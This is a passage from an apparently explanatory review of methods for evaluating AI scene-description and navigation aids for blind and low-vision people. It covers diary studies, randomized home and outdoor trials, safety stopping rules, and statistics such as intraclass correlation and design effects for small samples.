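The church pew example comes from *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which had the same lead researcher as the VisionPal study. Sixteen people spent two weeks using an app built on a Microsoft captioning model. The app described photos but could not read text aloud or answer questions. The researchers analysed 316 entries.

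| Measure | Microsoft captioning model | GPT-4o in VisionPal |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of descriptions, out of 3 | 1.96 | 2.9 |
| Descriptions with the top score | 32% | 92% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.76 | 4.13 |
| Average trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |

The descriptions clearly improved, and people were much more satisfied. They could also ask about details the description left out. But the two accuracy scores measure different things. The earlier coders judged how well a description matched what a sighted person would see, so a vague one could lose marks, while the later coders only counted hallucinations. "A packet on a table" might score low on the older scale but get full marks on the newer one.

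The trust ratings also used different scales. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues convert their 3.76 to 3.07 on a four-point scale. This is still higher than 2.43, but the answer options were worded differently. Researchers could measure the effect of the model alone by running both models on the same photos and scoring every description on both scales.

In the earlier study, people gave higher trust and satisfaction ratings to more accurate descriptions, perhaps because they could often check the result. In 12% of entries, they were testing the app on something they already knew, such as a sink full of their own dishes. The older model's mistakes were probably also easier to recognise. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may be plausible, which would make ratings a worse guide to accuracy.

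### Teaching people first, or leaving them to explore

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined a laboratory session with a diary to study how blind people steer an assistant's replies. Eleven participants practised five techniques with Be My AI, such as asking for less detail or stating a goal. They then used it in daily life for ten days and submitted 363 conversations, each with a note about its purpose. The researchers gave some guidance during the first three days only.

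In the laboratory, 10 of the 11 participants liked the idea of describing an object's appearance to help the app find it, and expected to use it again. But they described an object's appearance in fewer than 7% of their diary conversations, perhaps because it requires remembering what things look like. One woman said she would struggle to describe her own keychain.

The laboratory session also showed how politeness can distort feedback. Participants had to find an exit door and could tell the app whether its description had helped. One replied "helpful" even though she had not found the door from the app's answers alone. During the diary study, a few people accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine dials, which they could not easily check. Users' reports of success therefore need the same independent check as satisfaction ratings.

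Using a commercial product made the study more realistic, but the researchers saw only the conversations that people chose to submit, whereas VisionPal captured uses that the person might never have mentioned. However, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues asked for permission to share each conversation and published 408 from the laboratory and diary combined. Researchers can now test newer models on these conversations, although a different first reply would often have led the person to ask a different follow-up question.

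In *ViDscribe*, Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people test a website that uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to describe YouTube videos and answer questions about them. After a short introduction, participants watched whatever they liked for at least ten minutes a day on five days within a week. They could change settings such as the length of the descriptions and how often the descriptions interrupted the video.

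The website logged the videos and settings, and participants filled in a survey at the end of each day. Two researchers separately checked all 66 questions against the video from the moment the participant asked. This is easier than checking a diary photo, because the researchers can watch the same video the model received.

Over the week, the average description length people chose fell from 48 words to 33. Some complained that longer descriptions contained "AI fluff". A single session would have shown only their first preference. People also enjoyed videos more with their own settings than with the standard ones (3.97 compared with 3.45 out of 5). But they chose when to change the settings, so they may have made the effort for videos they already expected to enjoy.

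### Uses that never reach the diary

Most diaries record what people do with a system but not what they avoid doing with it. Two participants in *Say It My Way* said they would ask a sighted person about medication instead of risking an error. If many people do the same, a diary could show no dosage errors only because nobody asked the system about doses. Three people stopped using NavSight when the sun was too bright for them to see the screen, so there was less data from the hardest conditions.

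Researchers can look for these gaps by asking about needs instead of uses, as Starke and colleagues did with their spectacle camera. They can also use a written diary. In *Smart Glasses for CVI* (2025), two people with cerebral visual impairment, which affects how the brain processes what the eyes see, kept a diary on four chosen days over two weeks. They wrote down each difficulty, what they were doing, where they were and how they coped. They received hourly reminders and had daily contact with the researchers, which would be hard to maintain with a large group.

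Some logged uses have no completed survey. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), this was true of 12 of 60 entries, because people closed the app after the first description or the connection failed. A user who leaves quickly may have got what they needed or given up in frustration, so the missing ratings could bias the average in either direction. Researchers can ask about a few of these entries in the interview.

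Being watched may also change what people do. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) to Assess Situation-Level Predictors of Alcohol Use* explains that this effect varies and may be stronger in people who are highly motivated to report a change in their behaviour. *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* tested for this effect by comparing phone use before and after a period of repeated surveys, and found no significant change. A diary study of an existing product could make a similar comparison if participants agreed to share their earlier usage records.

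A study's requirements probably influence use more when the app is new. Gonzalez and colleagues asked for at least one photo a day and acknowledge that some people may have tested the app on familiar objects because they had no real need for it. The number of uses in such a study is a poor measure of how often people would open the app by choice. A longer study with no daily minimum would give a better estimate, but it would collect less data from occasional users.

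Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also told participants not to base critical decisions solely on the AI's answers. Similar studies should include this sensible precaution. But it probably discouraged some risky uses and encouraged people to check the AI's answers in others, so the study can't show how often unsupervised users would act on a wrong dose. Some participants asked about medication and food safety anyway. Researchers can study the remaining risk more safely by using invented labels and empty packets, or by asking people what they would have done next.

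Finally, a few people can dominate the results. In the VisionPal study, four of the 20 participants supplied 36% of the entries. To calculate how common each purpose was, the researchers worked out a percentage for each person and averaged those, which gives each person equal weight regardless of how many entries they made. For example, if one person reads text in 30 of 60 entries and another in none of six, reading makes up 45% of all the entries, but the average of the two people's percentages is 25%.

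The 22.2% false-answer rate pools everyone's questions, so it gives more weight to people who asked a lot. One participant asked 65 questions and another only six. The average of each person's own rate could be higher or lower, and the paper doesn't report it. Repeated entries from the same person also make the results less certain than 549 independent answers would.

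## Running controlled trials at home and outdoors

Unlike a diary, a controlled trial can measure how people would have managed without the assistant, by comparing it with the aids they already use. These trials can take place outside a laboratory. In a trial published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in 2021, Mass Eye and Ear, a teaching hospital in Boston, had 31 people with severe vision impairments wear a collision-warning device on their normal journeys for four weeks.

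### Switching the warnings on and off at random

Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable Devices Can Reduce Collision Risk in Blind and Visually Impaired People* (2021) describes a device made up of a sling bag, with a chest-height camera on its strap, and two wristbands. A processor in the bag uses movement in the camera's picture to work out whether the wearer is about to hit something. The wristband on the same side as the obstacle vibrates, and both vibrate if the obstacle is straight ahead. The warning depends on the time left before a collision instead of the distance, so standing beside a wall shouldn't set it off.

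The participants were 25 to 73 years old, and 19 had no more than light perception. All kept using their normal aid, which was a long cane for 28 and a guide dog for three. The device added warnings about obstacles at chest and head height.

The device switched at random between an active mode and a silent mode. In silent mode, which served as the control, it still detected hazards and recorded video, but the wristbands didn't vibrate. Each person had a different random schedule, according to the trial's registry entry, Mass Eye and Ear's *Collision Warning Device for Blind and Visually Impaired* (2017). Because each person used both modes during the same month, differences in eyesight, cane skills and neighbourhood should largely cancel out.

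The researchers didn't tell participants when the mode changed. Shaw reports in *Electronic Warning System for the Visually Impaired* that they described the device as a prototype that might not give warnings in some situations. If someone walked into a sign without a warning, they couldn't be sure whether the device was in silent mode or had missed the sign. This masking was only partial, since any vibration revealed that the device was active. A future trial could occasionally ask participants which mode they thought they were in, to see how often they guessed correctly.

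Researchers can turn automatic alerts off without telling users, but users would notice if an assistant stopped answering their questions. Researchers could instead openly provide the assistant in randomly chosen weeks. To find out which of two AI models helps more, they could secretly switch between them.

### How reviewers identified contacts on video

The researchers measured contacts per 100 true hazards per hour. They adjusted for the number of hazards because a crowded station has more to bump into than an empty pavement. For example, someone who touches 12 of 80 hazards in an hour and a half of walking makes 15 contacts per 100 hazards, or 10 per 100 hazards per hour.

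Dividing by hours as well makes the rate fall as a person walks for longer, even if they walk no more safely. If the same person walks for another hour and a half and still touches 15% of the hazards, the rate for the whole three hours falls to 5. The random schedule should give both modes similar hours, so this affects the comparison less than it affects the rates themselves. Publishing contacts per 100 hazards and contacts per hour separately would be clearer.

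In *Data Acquisition, Processing, and Reduction for Home-Use Trial*, Pundlik, Baliutaviciute and colleagues (2020) explain how the team found the contacts. Software picked out each time the device detected a collision risk, counting detections within two seconds of each other as one event. Reviewers then watched a short clip of each event. The software had cropped out the text showing the mode, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the person had received a warning.

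The reviewers first decided whether the device had been working normally, and then whether the person was on course to hit the object. If so, they decided whether the person had touched it with the body, with the cane or not at all. The chest camera often didn't capture the tip of the cane, so the reviewers had to infer some contacts from a sudden pause, a sharp turn or a jolt of the camera. A more violent jolt with the object close to the lens suggested contact with the body.

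Two reviewers separately judged 2,712 events from 38 hours of use by ten participants. The table gives their agreement before they discussed their differences. Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Device working normally | 96% | 0.67 |
| True hazard | 79% | 0.57 |
| Any contact | 68% | 0.24 |
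| Body contact | 66% | 0.05 |

For body contacts, chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. The reviewers settled their differences by discussion, but the final labels could still be wrong. They didn't know which mode was in use, so their mistakes should have affected both modes about equally, and are more likely to have made a benefit look smaller than to have created a false one.

The published counts also imply that neither reviewer saw a true hazard in 1,244 of the valid events, or 33 an hour. At that rate, someone using the active mode would feel an unnecessary vibration about every two minutes.

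Reviewing an event took roughly a minute, and the trial produced more than 29,000 events, so reviewing them all would have taken each of the two reviewers at least 483 hours. Pundlik and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict which events the reviewers would disagree about, so that only those needed a second review. On new events, the program found all 25 disagreements when one reviewer went first and 25 of 34 when the other did. It cut the number of second reviews by about four fifths.

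### Where the 37% reduction comes from

The median contact rate was 13.8 in silent mode and 9.3 in active mode, a reduction of 33%:

(13.8 − 9.3) ÷ 13.8 = 0.33.

The published 37% reduction comes from a regression that compared the two modes while adjusting for factors such as remaining vision and previous falls. Ophthalmology Times' *Collision warning device developed for visually impaired patients* (2021) reports that the regression gave a rate ratio of 0.63, meaning the contact rate in active mode was 63% of the rate in silent mode. The 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.73, a reduction of 27% to 46%.

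The two methods can disagree because a median depends only on the person in the middle of each list. If three people's rates fall from 6 to 3, 15 to 10 and 30 to 15, the median falls from 15 to 10, or by 33%, although two of the three halved their rate. Averaging the three ratios, by multiplying them and taking the cube root, gives a reduction of 45%.

Both figures include contacts made with the cane. Touching a bollard with a cane is often how a blind person discovers it, so fewer cane contacts don't necessarily mean safer walking. However, Physician's Weekly reports that body contacts fell by 36%, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on counting the cane. (Body contacts are also the events on which the reviewers agreed least.)

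The results cover only hazards that the device detected. If it missed a branch at head height, for example, nobody reviewed the collision. If the device detected the hazards behind 60% of a person's collisions, reducing those collisions by 37% would prevent only about 22% of the total (0.6 × 37%).

Silent mode may also differ from having no device. People who expect a warning might sweep their cane less carefully, which would raise the number of contacts in silent mode and exaggerate the benefit. Physician's Weekly mentions the opposite possibility, that collisions in silent mode made people more cautious. Adding a week in which participants wore the camera but knew it would give no warnings would help measure both effects.

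The registry entry lists 49 participants, but the published results cover 31. The difference may be partly due to eligibility, since the registered trial also accepted people with hemianopia, who have lost half of their visual field. Two of the researchers are listed as inventors on the device's patent, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Six weeks with magnifying glasses and six without

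Some devices can't be hidden from the people using them. In *The Usefulness of a Wearable Electronic Vision Enhancement System*, Miller, Crossland and colleagues (2025) therefore tested smart glasses in an open crossover trial, in which each participant uses both the device and the comparison, in random order. The 34 participants, whose average age was 80, had age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. The Eye5 glasses show the wearer a magnified camera image with adjustable contrast. They don't describe the scene, but the trial is a useful model for testing glasses that do.

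Half the participants had the glasses alongside their existing aids for about six weeks, then only their existing aids for six weeks. The other half did the reverse. Before the trial, everyone had a low-vision assessment to improve their spectacles, magnifiers and use of the technology they owned. This made the trial a tougher and fairer test of the glasses, because each person's other aids already suited them. The researchers also made scripted phone calls during the weeks without the glasses, so that people received similar attention throughout.

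Participants rated how difficult they found everyday tasks such as reading post. The researchers converted the ratings to logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds, and reported an average improvement of 0.26 with the glasses (95% interval 0.04 to 0.48). But the published average scores for the two groups show improvements of 0.12 and 0.14. The reported figure appears to be the sum of these improvements instead of their average, 0.13. Using the average would halve the benefit without changing the result of the statistical test. An improvement of 0.13 logits raises the odds of choosing the easier of two neighbouring ratings by about 14%.

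Two measures of quality of life showed no clear change, and most participants preferred their existing aids. No more than two of the 34 preferred the glasses for any one task, including recognising people across a room, even though 15 of the 18 people who gave a rating for that task found the glasses better than their best alternative. Participants complained about the narrow field of view and the image quality.

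The number of people willing to buy the glasses also fell over the six weeks, from 25 when the researchers delivered them to eight when they collected them. The glasses cost £3,999, and the median amount people would pay fell from £300 to nothing. A trial that ended after the first demonstration would have produced much more favourable results.

The 34 participants may have been more enthusiastic than most patients. Another eight people tried the glasses at the first visit and declined to continue, six of them because their vision didn't improve enough. They were older, with an average age of 86. Participants and researchers also knew who had the glasses, and the same optometrist collected all the answers. This could have made the ratings too positive, although people evidently still felt able to reject the glasses.

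### Walking unfamiliar routes outdoors

A navigation trial needs routes that participants don't know, so it can't take place in their own neighbourhoods. *InSight* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an iPhone app of the same name with 21 people in three areas that none of them had visited. The app gives directions and announces objects, for example "bicycle in two meters at eleven o'clock". Each route was about 300 metres long and had five turns and two crossings with traffic lights. Participants used Apple Maps on one route, InSight's offline version on another and its online version on the third. They could use their white canes throughout.

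With the online version of InSight, 86% of participants (probably 18 of 21) finished within five metres of the destination, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 95%. Both versions had higher success rates and lower workload ratings than Apple Maps.

The researchers varied the order of the three systems but always tested each one in its own area. If the Apple Maps area had worse GPS reception or more confusing crossings, Apple Maps would look worse for reasons unrelated to the app. Matching the routes' length and number of turns reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With 21 people and three routes, the researchers could have had seven people use each system on each route.

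Eight of the 21 participants didn't list Apple Maps among the apps they used, and several of those eight used BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Comparing InSight with each person's preferred combination of apps would better show whether it improves on what they already have.

*Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses* (Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared using a cane alone with using a cane and talking glasses. Twenty-nine blind students with an average age of 15 walked a 100-metre route inside their school and a 410-metre route outside.

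| Average result | Cane alone | Cane and glasses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions indoors | 4.3 | 2.0 | −53% |
| Collisions outdoors | 1.6 | 0.6 | −62% |
| Time indoors | 229 s | 255 s | +11% |
| Time outdoors | 578 s | 626 s | +8% |

These reductions are larger than those in the home trial in Boston, but the evidence is weaker. Gogate and colleagues call their design a crossover but don't describe a random order, and their account of the indoor course suggests that students walked it with the cane first. If so, they would have known the route better when they put on the glasses. The slower pace may also explain some of the reduction. A third walk with the cane alone, at the slower speed, could test this.

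The paper also has a separate row for "obstacle collisions", which observers recorded as present or absent. Outdoors, the average rose from 0.1 with the cane to 0.6 with the glasses, which would mean that the share of students with such a collision rose from about 10% to 60%. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the fall in the number of collisions. One of the researchers is also affiliated with a technology company in Bengaluru, apparently the maker of the glasses.

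Collision counts from these trials can't be compared directly because the trials define collisions differently. Zheng and colleagues counted only unintended contacts with the body, reasoning that a cane is meant to touch things. Gogate and colleagues' definition appears to include the cane, so tapping a bin with a cane and then walking around it would probably count as a collision in their trial but not in Zheng and colleagues'.

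### The case for laboratory tests

Laboratory tests are easier to repeat. In 2015 the Boston team tested an earlier version of its device, which beeped without indicating a direction, on an indoor obstacle course. The course was a loop of about 41 metres with 46 stationary obstacles at various heights (Dalton, 2015). Everyone walked it with and without the device. They all faced the same obstacles, whereas at home one person might encounter several low branches in a week and another none.

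A laboratory is also safer. Researchers can make obstacles soft and stop a walk before anyone gets hurt, which matters most when nobody yet knows how a new device fails. *Measuring Pedestrian Collision Detection With Peripheral Field Loss* describes a virtual-reality simulator that can send a pedestrian straight towards the participant without risk of injury. When people with normal sight judged whether they would hit a virtual pedestrian, their answers closely followed the calculated passing distance. The paper also cites a review that called the lack of objective measures a major failing of many vision rehabilitation trials.

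Laboratory tests also take much less time and effort per comparison. The home trial in Boston produced 368 hours of walking video, most of it uneventful. A team could try four kinds of vibration on an obstacle course with the same people in a few days, then take only the best into a month-long home trial. Developers who update an AI model every few months will rarely have time to run a new home trial for each version.

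### Testing whether laboratory results predict benefit at home

Today's Medical Developments reported that the device reduced collisions on the 2015 course by about 37%, with little change in walking speed. Collisions fell by the same percentage in the later home trial, but this is weak evidence that the course predicts benefit at home, because the two studies tested different groups. The 25 people on the course had tunnel vision or hemianopia, while most participants in the home trial had only light perception or none. The warnings and the kinds of obstacle also differed.

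Results varied even between laboratory tests. In the 2015 study, collisions fell by 43% among the people with tunnel vision. The team later used hanging obstacles to test the wristband version with four blind and eight blindfolded sighted people, and the median number of collisions fell by 65%, from 11.5 to 4. A home result of 50% or 60% would also have been close to one of the laboratory results.

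A better test would measure the same people in a controlled setting and at home. *In-clinic versus at-home gait kinematics in adults with and without stroke* is an example from another field. Participants walked in front of a camera in a clinic, then filmed themselves walking at home within 48 hours, with the same camera and no researcher present. For a collision device, 40 people could walk an obstacle course with the warnings on and off, then wear the same device at home for a month while the warnings switched on and off at random.

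If the course works as a substitute, the people who benefit most on it should also benefit most at home. The correlation won't be perfect, because both measurements contain noise. The highest correlation that researchers could expect is about

√(reliability of the course × reliability of the home measure),

where reliability is the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the maximum is 0.63. A correlation of 0.6 would then be excellent, while the same 0.6 between two very reliable measures would leave a lot unexplained.

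A developer choosing between designs needs laboratory tests that rank devices in the same order as home trials. Checking this takes several devices, because a random ranking of two would be correct half the time, while a random ranking of four would be correct only once in 24 tries. The researchers should also publish their laboratory predictions before they see the home results.

In their trial, Miller and colleagues measured symptoms such as eye strain and disorientation at the first clinic visit and again after the weeks at home. The scores rose, and the two sets were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03), so the short test in the clinic did not predict who would feel ill at home.

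### Training, carryover and software updates

Participants need enough training with a new device for a trial to test it fairly. Miller and colleagues left the glasses with participants only after they had completed a set of operations without prompting, which took an average of two hours and at least two sessions. Zheng and colleagues allowed about ten minutes of practice, which may be too little for someone who has never followed clock directions while crossing a road. Researchers should also offer a refresher on the cane or existing app, because otherwise part of the measured benefit could come from the extra coaching.

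Carryover happens when one part of a trial affects the next. If someone learns from a device's vibration that a sign hangs low outside the bakery, they will avoid the sign in silent mode too, and the device will look less useful than it is. Switching modes frequently makes carryover more likely, although it balances the weather and routes better than two long periods would. A gap between periods can let some effects fade, but the person will still remember the sign. Researchers can check for carryover by analysing familiar and unfamiliar places separately.

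Miller and colleagues left no gap between the periods with and without the glasses because they assumed the glasses had no effect once people took them off. They found no sign of carryover, though a comparison of 15 people with 17 could easily miss a moderate effect. The order seemed to affect who completed the questionnaires. Four people who had the glasses first declined the final quality-of-life questionnaires, possibly because they felt their part was over once they no longer had the glasses. Explaining beforehand why the weeks without the glasses matter might help.

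Software updates can further confuse the results of an AI trial. Suppose everyone starts a crossover trial on the same day and the company improves its model halfway through. People who get the device first use the old model, and people who get it second use the new one. The average benefit then describes neither model, and the difference between the groups looks like carryover. With random switching, an update reaches both modes at the same time, so the comparison remains fair, but the benefit may still change partway through.

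The simplest solution is to keep the same model version for the whole trial, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did with GPT-4o in their diary study. If the company controls the model and won't agree to this, the team can record the version at every use and run a small set of saved test questions each day to detect unannounced changes. An urgent safety fix has to be installed even during the trial, so the team should decide in advance how to handle one. They can report the results from before and after the fix separately.

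### Adverse events and stopping rules

An adverse event is any harm during a trial, whether or not the device caused it. In the Boston trial, six people reported eight minor ones, such as brushing against an object, and nobody reported a serious one. In Miller and colleagues' trial, one participant fainted early on. The researchers couldn't attribute this directly to the glasses, but they then excluded people with balance disorders, heart disease or uncontrolled high blood pressure. Later, 21 of the 34 participants reported discomfort from the device and ten reported headaches, mostly slight. Two stopped using the glasses because of side effects.

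The same researchers asked people not to use the glasses while moving about, because nobody knew whether wearing them would increase the risk of falling. This was sensible, but it means the trial can't show that walking in them is safe.

On outdoor routes, a companion who prevents injuries can also hide the device's failures. One of Zheng and colleagues' experimenters walked close to each participant and stepped in only when their safety was at risk. These interventions didn't count as requests for help. Researchers should count them separately, since a person who reaches the destination after being pulled back from a kerb hasn't completed the route safely. A companion also can't prevent every accident. While Zheng and colleagues were observing a blind man before they designed the app, he walked into a parked e-scooter that his cane had missed and nearly fell.

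Stopping rules are set in advance and define what will pause or end a trial. They can't depend on statistical proof of harm, because several people might be hurt before chance became an unlikely explanation. For example, if a device has no effect on falls and people spend equal time in each mode, there is still a one in eight chance that three falls would all happen in active mode. A reasonable rule would pause the trial after any serious injury that the device could have caused, or after any instruction that could have led to one, such as telling someone to cross in front of a moving car.

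Someone outside the research team should review these events, because checking the mode would unmask the researchers. Mass Eye and Ear registered the Boston trial as having no data monitoring committee. For a small trial of an addition to the cane, one independent clinician and an experienced cane user could review the events. They should also be wary of ending a trial early because the device seems to work, since early results from a small group often exaggerate the benefit.

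Randomly silencing alerts can be dangerous if people already depend on them. The Boston participants travelled with a cane or dog before and during the trial, and they knew the prototype might miss things. It would be much riskier to secretly switch off alerts in a product that someone had relied on for a year. In that case, researchers should compare the two conditions but tell the person when the alerts are off.

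## Analysing results from few people and many observations

Home tests, diaries and trials collect a lot of data from few people. A camera that saves one frame per second for half an hour produces 1,800 frames, and a two-week diary can contain hundreds of answers, but these studies often have only 12 or 20 participants. Counting every frame or answer as a separate test makes the results look much more certain than they are.

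### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand tests

Suppose 12 people film themselves cooking, and a step tracker labels about 83 frames from each video, or 1,000 in total. One cook's camera points at the ceiling. The tracker gets nearly all of that cook's frames wrong for the same reason, so the eightieth wrong frame adds almost no information beyond the first few. A thousand frames from a thousand kitchens would give a much better estimate of how often cameras point at the ceiling. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing cultural values in language models, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of pooling repeated measurements as if they were independent.

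The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a number from 0 to 1 that says how alike repeated observations from one person are, compared with those from different people:

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within people),

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. At 0, two answers from the same person are no more alike than two from strangers. At 1, all of a person's answers have the same result, so one answer each would have been enough.

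The design effect is the factor by which this grouping inflates the variance of an average. If each person contributes m observations,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With 83 frames per person and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 9.2. The 1,000 frames therefore contain about as much information as 109 independent ones, and the true margin of error is about three times that given by a calculation that treats every frame as independent. Extra frames from the same 12 people hardly help, because at an ICC of 0.1 the equivalent number of independent frames can never exceed 12 ÷ 0.1, or 120. The real ICC may well be higher, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and at 0.3 the limit falls to 40.

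In controlled trials too, making the groups larger can't always make up for having few of them. According to *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, a trial with 10 or 20 groups in each arm can have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) only if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is below about 0.06, however large the groups are.

Running a model several times on the same image adds even less, because it averages out only the model's own randomness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. OSCAR's three predictions per recipe step made each step's score steadier, but the sample was still 12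 kitchens.

### The margin of error in the diary study

GPT-4o's 22.2% false-answer rate in the two-week diary study is a share of the 549 answerable questions. If the replies to them were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 549) = 3.5 points.

The answerable questions came from 20 people, who asked about 27 each. Assuming an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, the design effect is 3.6 and the margin of error grows to 6.6 points.

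Uneven numbers per person widen it further. If the person who asked the most questions happens to take unusually hard photos, the whole result shifts. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a version of the design effect that allows for this:

1 + ((CV² + 1) × average m − 1) × ICC.

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. They recommend adjusting for uneven sizes when the CV is above 0.23. In the diary study it is about 0.54, assuming that each person's share of the answerable questions matched their share of all 626 questions. Adjusting for this raises the design effect to 4.4 and the margin to 7.3 points.

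The result depends heavily on the ICC, which Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report. The table shows the margin for several ICC values, allowing for the uneven numbers.

| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 549 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 202 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 124 | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.9 | 70 | 9.8 |

With an ICC of 0.1, the standard deviation of error rates between people would be about 13 percentage points, and many people's rates would fall between 9% and 35%. This seems plausible for people who photograph different things, but it is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0 and 0.20, with a very wide range.

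Evaluations of AI can have higher ICCs. Miller found that, for a set of maths problems that each appear in ten languages, accounting for the grouping multiplied the standard error by 1.88, which implies an ICC of about 0.28. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found an ICC of 0.25 to 0.29 for comments about the same scientific paper. This range is on the log-odds scale, and at an error rate near 22% it corresponds to roughly 0.15 to 0.2 in the table.

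The multiplier of 1.96 is also slightly too small for 20 people. Rutterford and colleagues suggest using the t-distribution when there are few groups, which raises the multiplier to 2.09 and the margin from 7.3 to 7.8 points. With an ICC of 0.1, the interval for the false-answer rate therefore runs from about 14% to 30%. GPT-4o's error rate was still far too high for reading medicine labels, but the study can't distinguish an error rate of one in seven from one of nearly one in three. Publishing the number of false answers for each participant would let readers calculate the ICC instead of assuming it.

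Standard software can also produce intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small benchmarks and found that the usual intervals, including those adjusted for grouping, contained the true accuracy less often than they should. The usual formula gives a margin of zero when a model gets every question right. For independent answers, they recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem, or a Bayesian interval, and for grouped answers, a Bayesian method that models the groups directly.

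Another option is to resample the data many times and see how much the average changes. The software described in *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups, so a person's answers are included or left out together. With only 12 people, though, the resamples can't include kinds of kitchen that nobody recorded.

### How many homes to record

Before choosing a sample size, researchers have to decide which population the result should describe. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. OSCAR's 66.7% describes the 12 recorded kitchens almost exactly, but how well it applies to kitchens the researchers never visited is uncertain.

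If each home gives one score, the margin for the average is

t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of homes).

The 12 kitchen scores had a standard deviation of 18.7 points. The table shows the margin for different numbers of homes, assuming the same spread.

| Homes | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| 6 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 24 | 8 |
| 57 | 5 |
| 152 | 3 |

Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many homes. If a team expects one home in ten to drop out, it should recruit 64 to finish with 57.

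Even 57 homes is only a rough target, because 12 homes give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 13 to 32 points. A margin of 5 points would require 30 homes if it is 13 and nearly 160 if it is 32. Rutterford and colleagues describe internal pilots, in which researchers recalculate the sample size partway through a study. A team could recalculate the spread after 20 homes, as long as it doesn't check whether its assistant is performing better than the alternative.

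Comparing two assistants can take fewer homes, because both can process the same recordings. Suppose the scores of two assistants have the same 18.7-point spread and a correlation of 0.8, meaning that both tend to score poorly in the same kitchens. Estimating the difference between them to within 5 points would then take 24 homes, compared with almost 220 in total if each assistant were tested in separate homes. With a correlation of 0.5, testing both on the same recordings would take 57 homes.

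### More homes or more sessions per home

Because OSCAR has only one session per home, its standard deviation of 18.7 points combines differences between homes, dishes and days with chance variation within each session. A tracker with a two-in-three chance of getting any step right, in every kitchen, would still score unevenly on recipes of about eight steps, and that alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 17 points. The range from 40% to 100% therefore does not establish that some kitchens are consistently harder than others. Repeated sessions in the same homes would show whether they are.

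For a fixed total number of sessions, more homes always give a smaller margin than more sessions per home. The margin depends on

√((variance between homes + variance between sessions ÷ sessions per home) ÷ number of homes).

Repeating sessions in the same homes reduces only the error due to variation between sessions, while adding homes also reduces the error due to variation between homes. *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* likewise found in simulations that, for a fixed total sample, adding groups increased statistical power more than enlarging them.

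Cost can change the answer, because recruiting a household takes far more work than filming it again. Rutterford and colleagues give the most efficient number of sessions per home as

(standard deviation between sessions ÷ standard deviation between homes) × √(cost per home ÷ cost per session).

Suppose the budget is £18,000, recruiting and setting up a home costs £600, and filming and labelling each session costs £150. The table gives the margin in points for two ways of splitting the same total variance.

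| Homes × sessions | Half the variance is between homes | One fifth is between homes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 20 × 2 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 15 × 4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 10 × 8 | 10.0 | 7.3 |

Two sessions per home is a good compromise when nobody knows the split. It gives the smallest margin in the first case and nearly the smallest in the second, and it lets the team estimate the split for the next study. A third session is worthwhile if the team also wants to compare dishes or lighting within a home.

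### What a mixed-effects model can separate

An average can't show why accuracy is low. A mixed-effects model estimates the influence of recorded conditions while allowing for the fact that some people, homes and tasks are harder than others. For right-or-wrong answers, it could be

ln(odds of a correct answer) = a + b₁ × light + b₂ × framing + b₃ × vision level + person + home + task.

Light, framing and vision level are fixed effects, which means the model estimates coefficients for them that apply to everybody. Light and framing have one coefficient each, and vision level has one for each category after the first. Person, home and task are random effects. For each of these, the model assumes that the values come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. It also pulls its estimates for people with few observations towards the average, so that two bad photos don't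 make someone who asked six questions look like an extreme case.

Suppose an assistant answers 75% of an average person's questions correctly in good light, and dim light lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5. Its accuracy for that person then falls to 65%. The same change in log-odds lowers accuracy from 62% to 50% for someone whose own effect is −0.6.

The widths of the random effects are useful because they show where performance varies. NIST compared two sets of questions on which the models it tested averaged about 83%. On one set, a model's results varied less when it answered the same question repeatedly, but more from question to question. Two kitchen assistants with 80% accuracy could differ in a similar way. One might fail occasionally in every home, while the other works perfectly in most homes and is useless in a few. The second needs a way to detect those homes before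 anyone relies on it.

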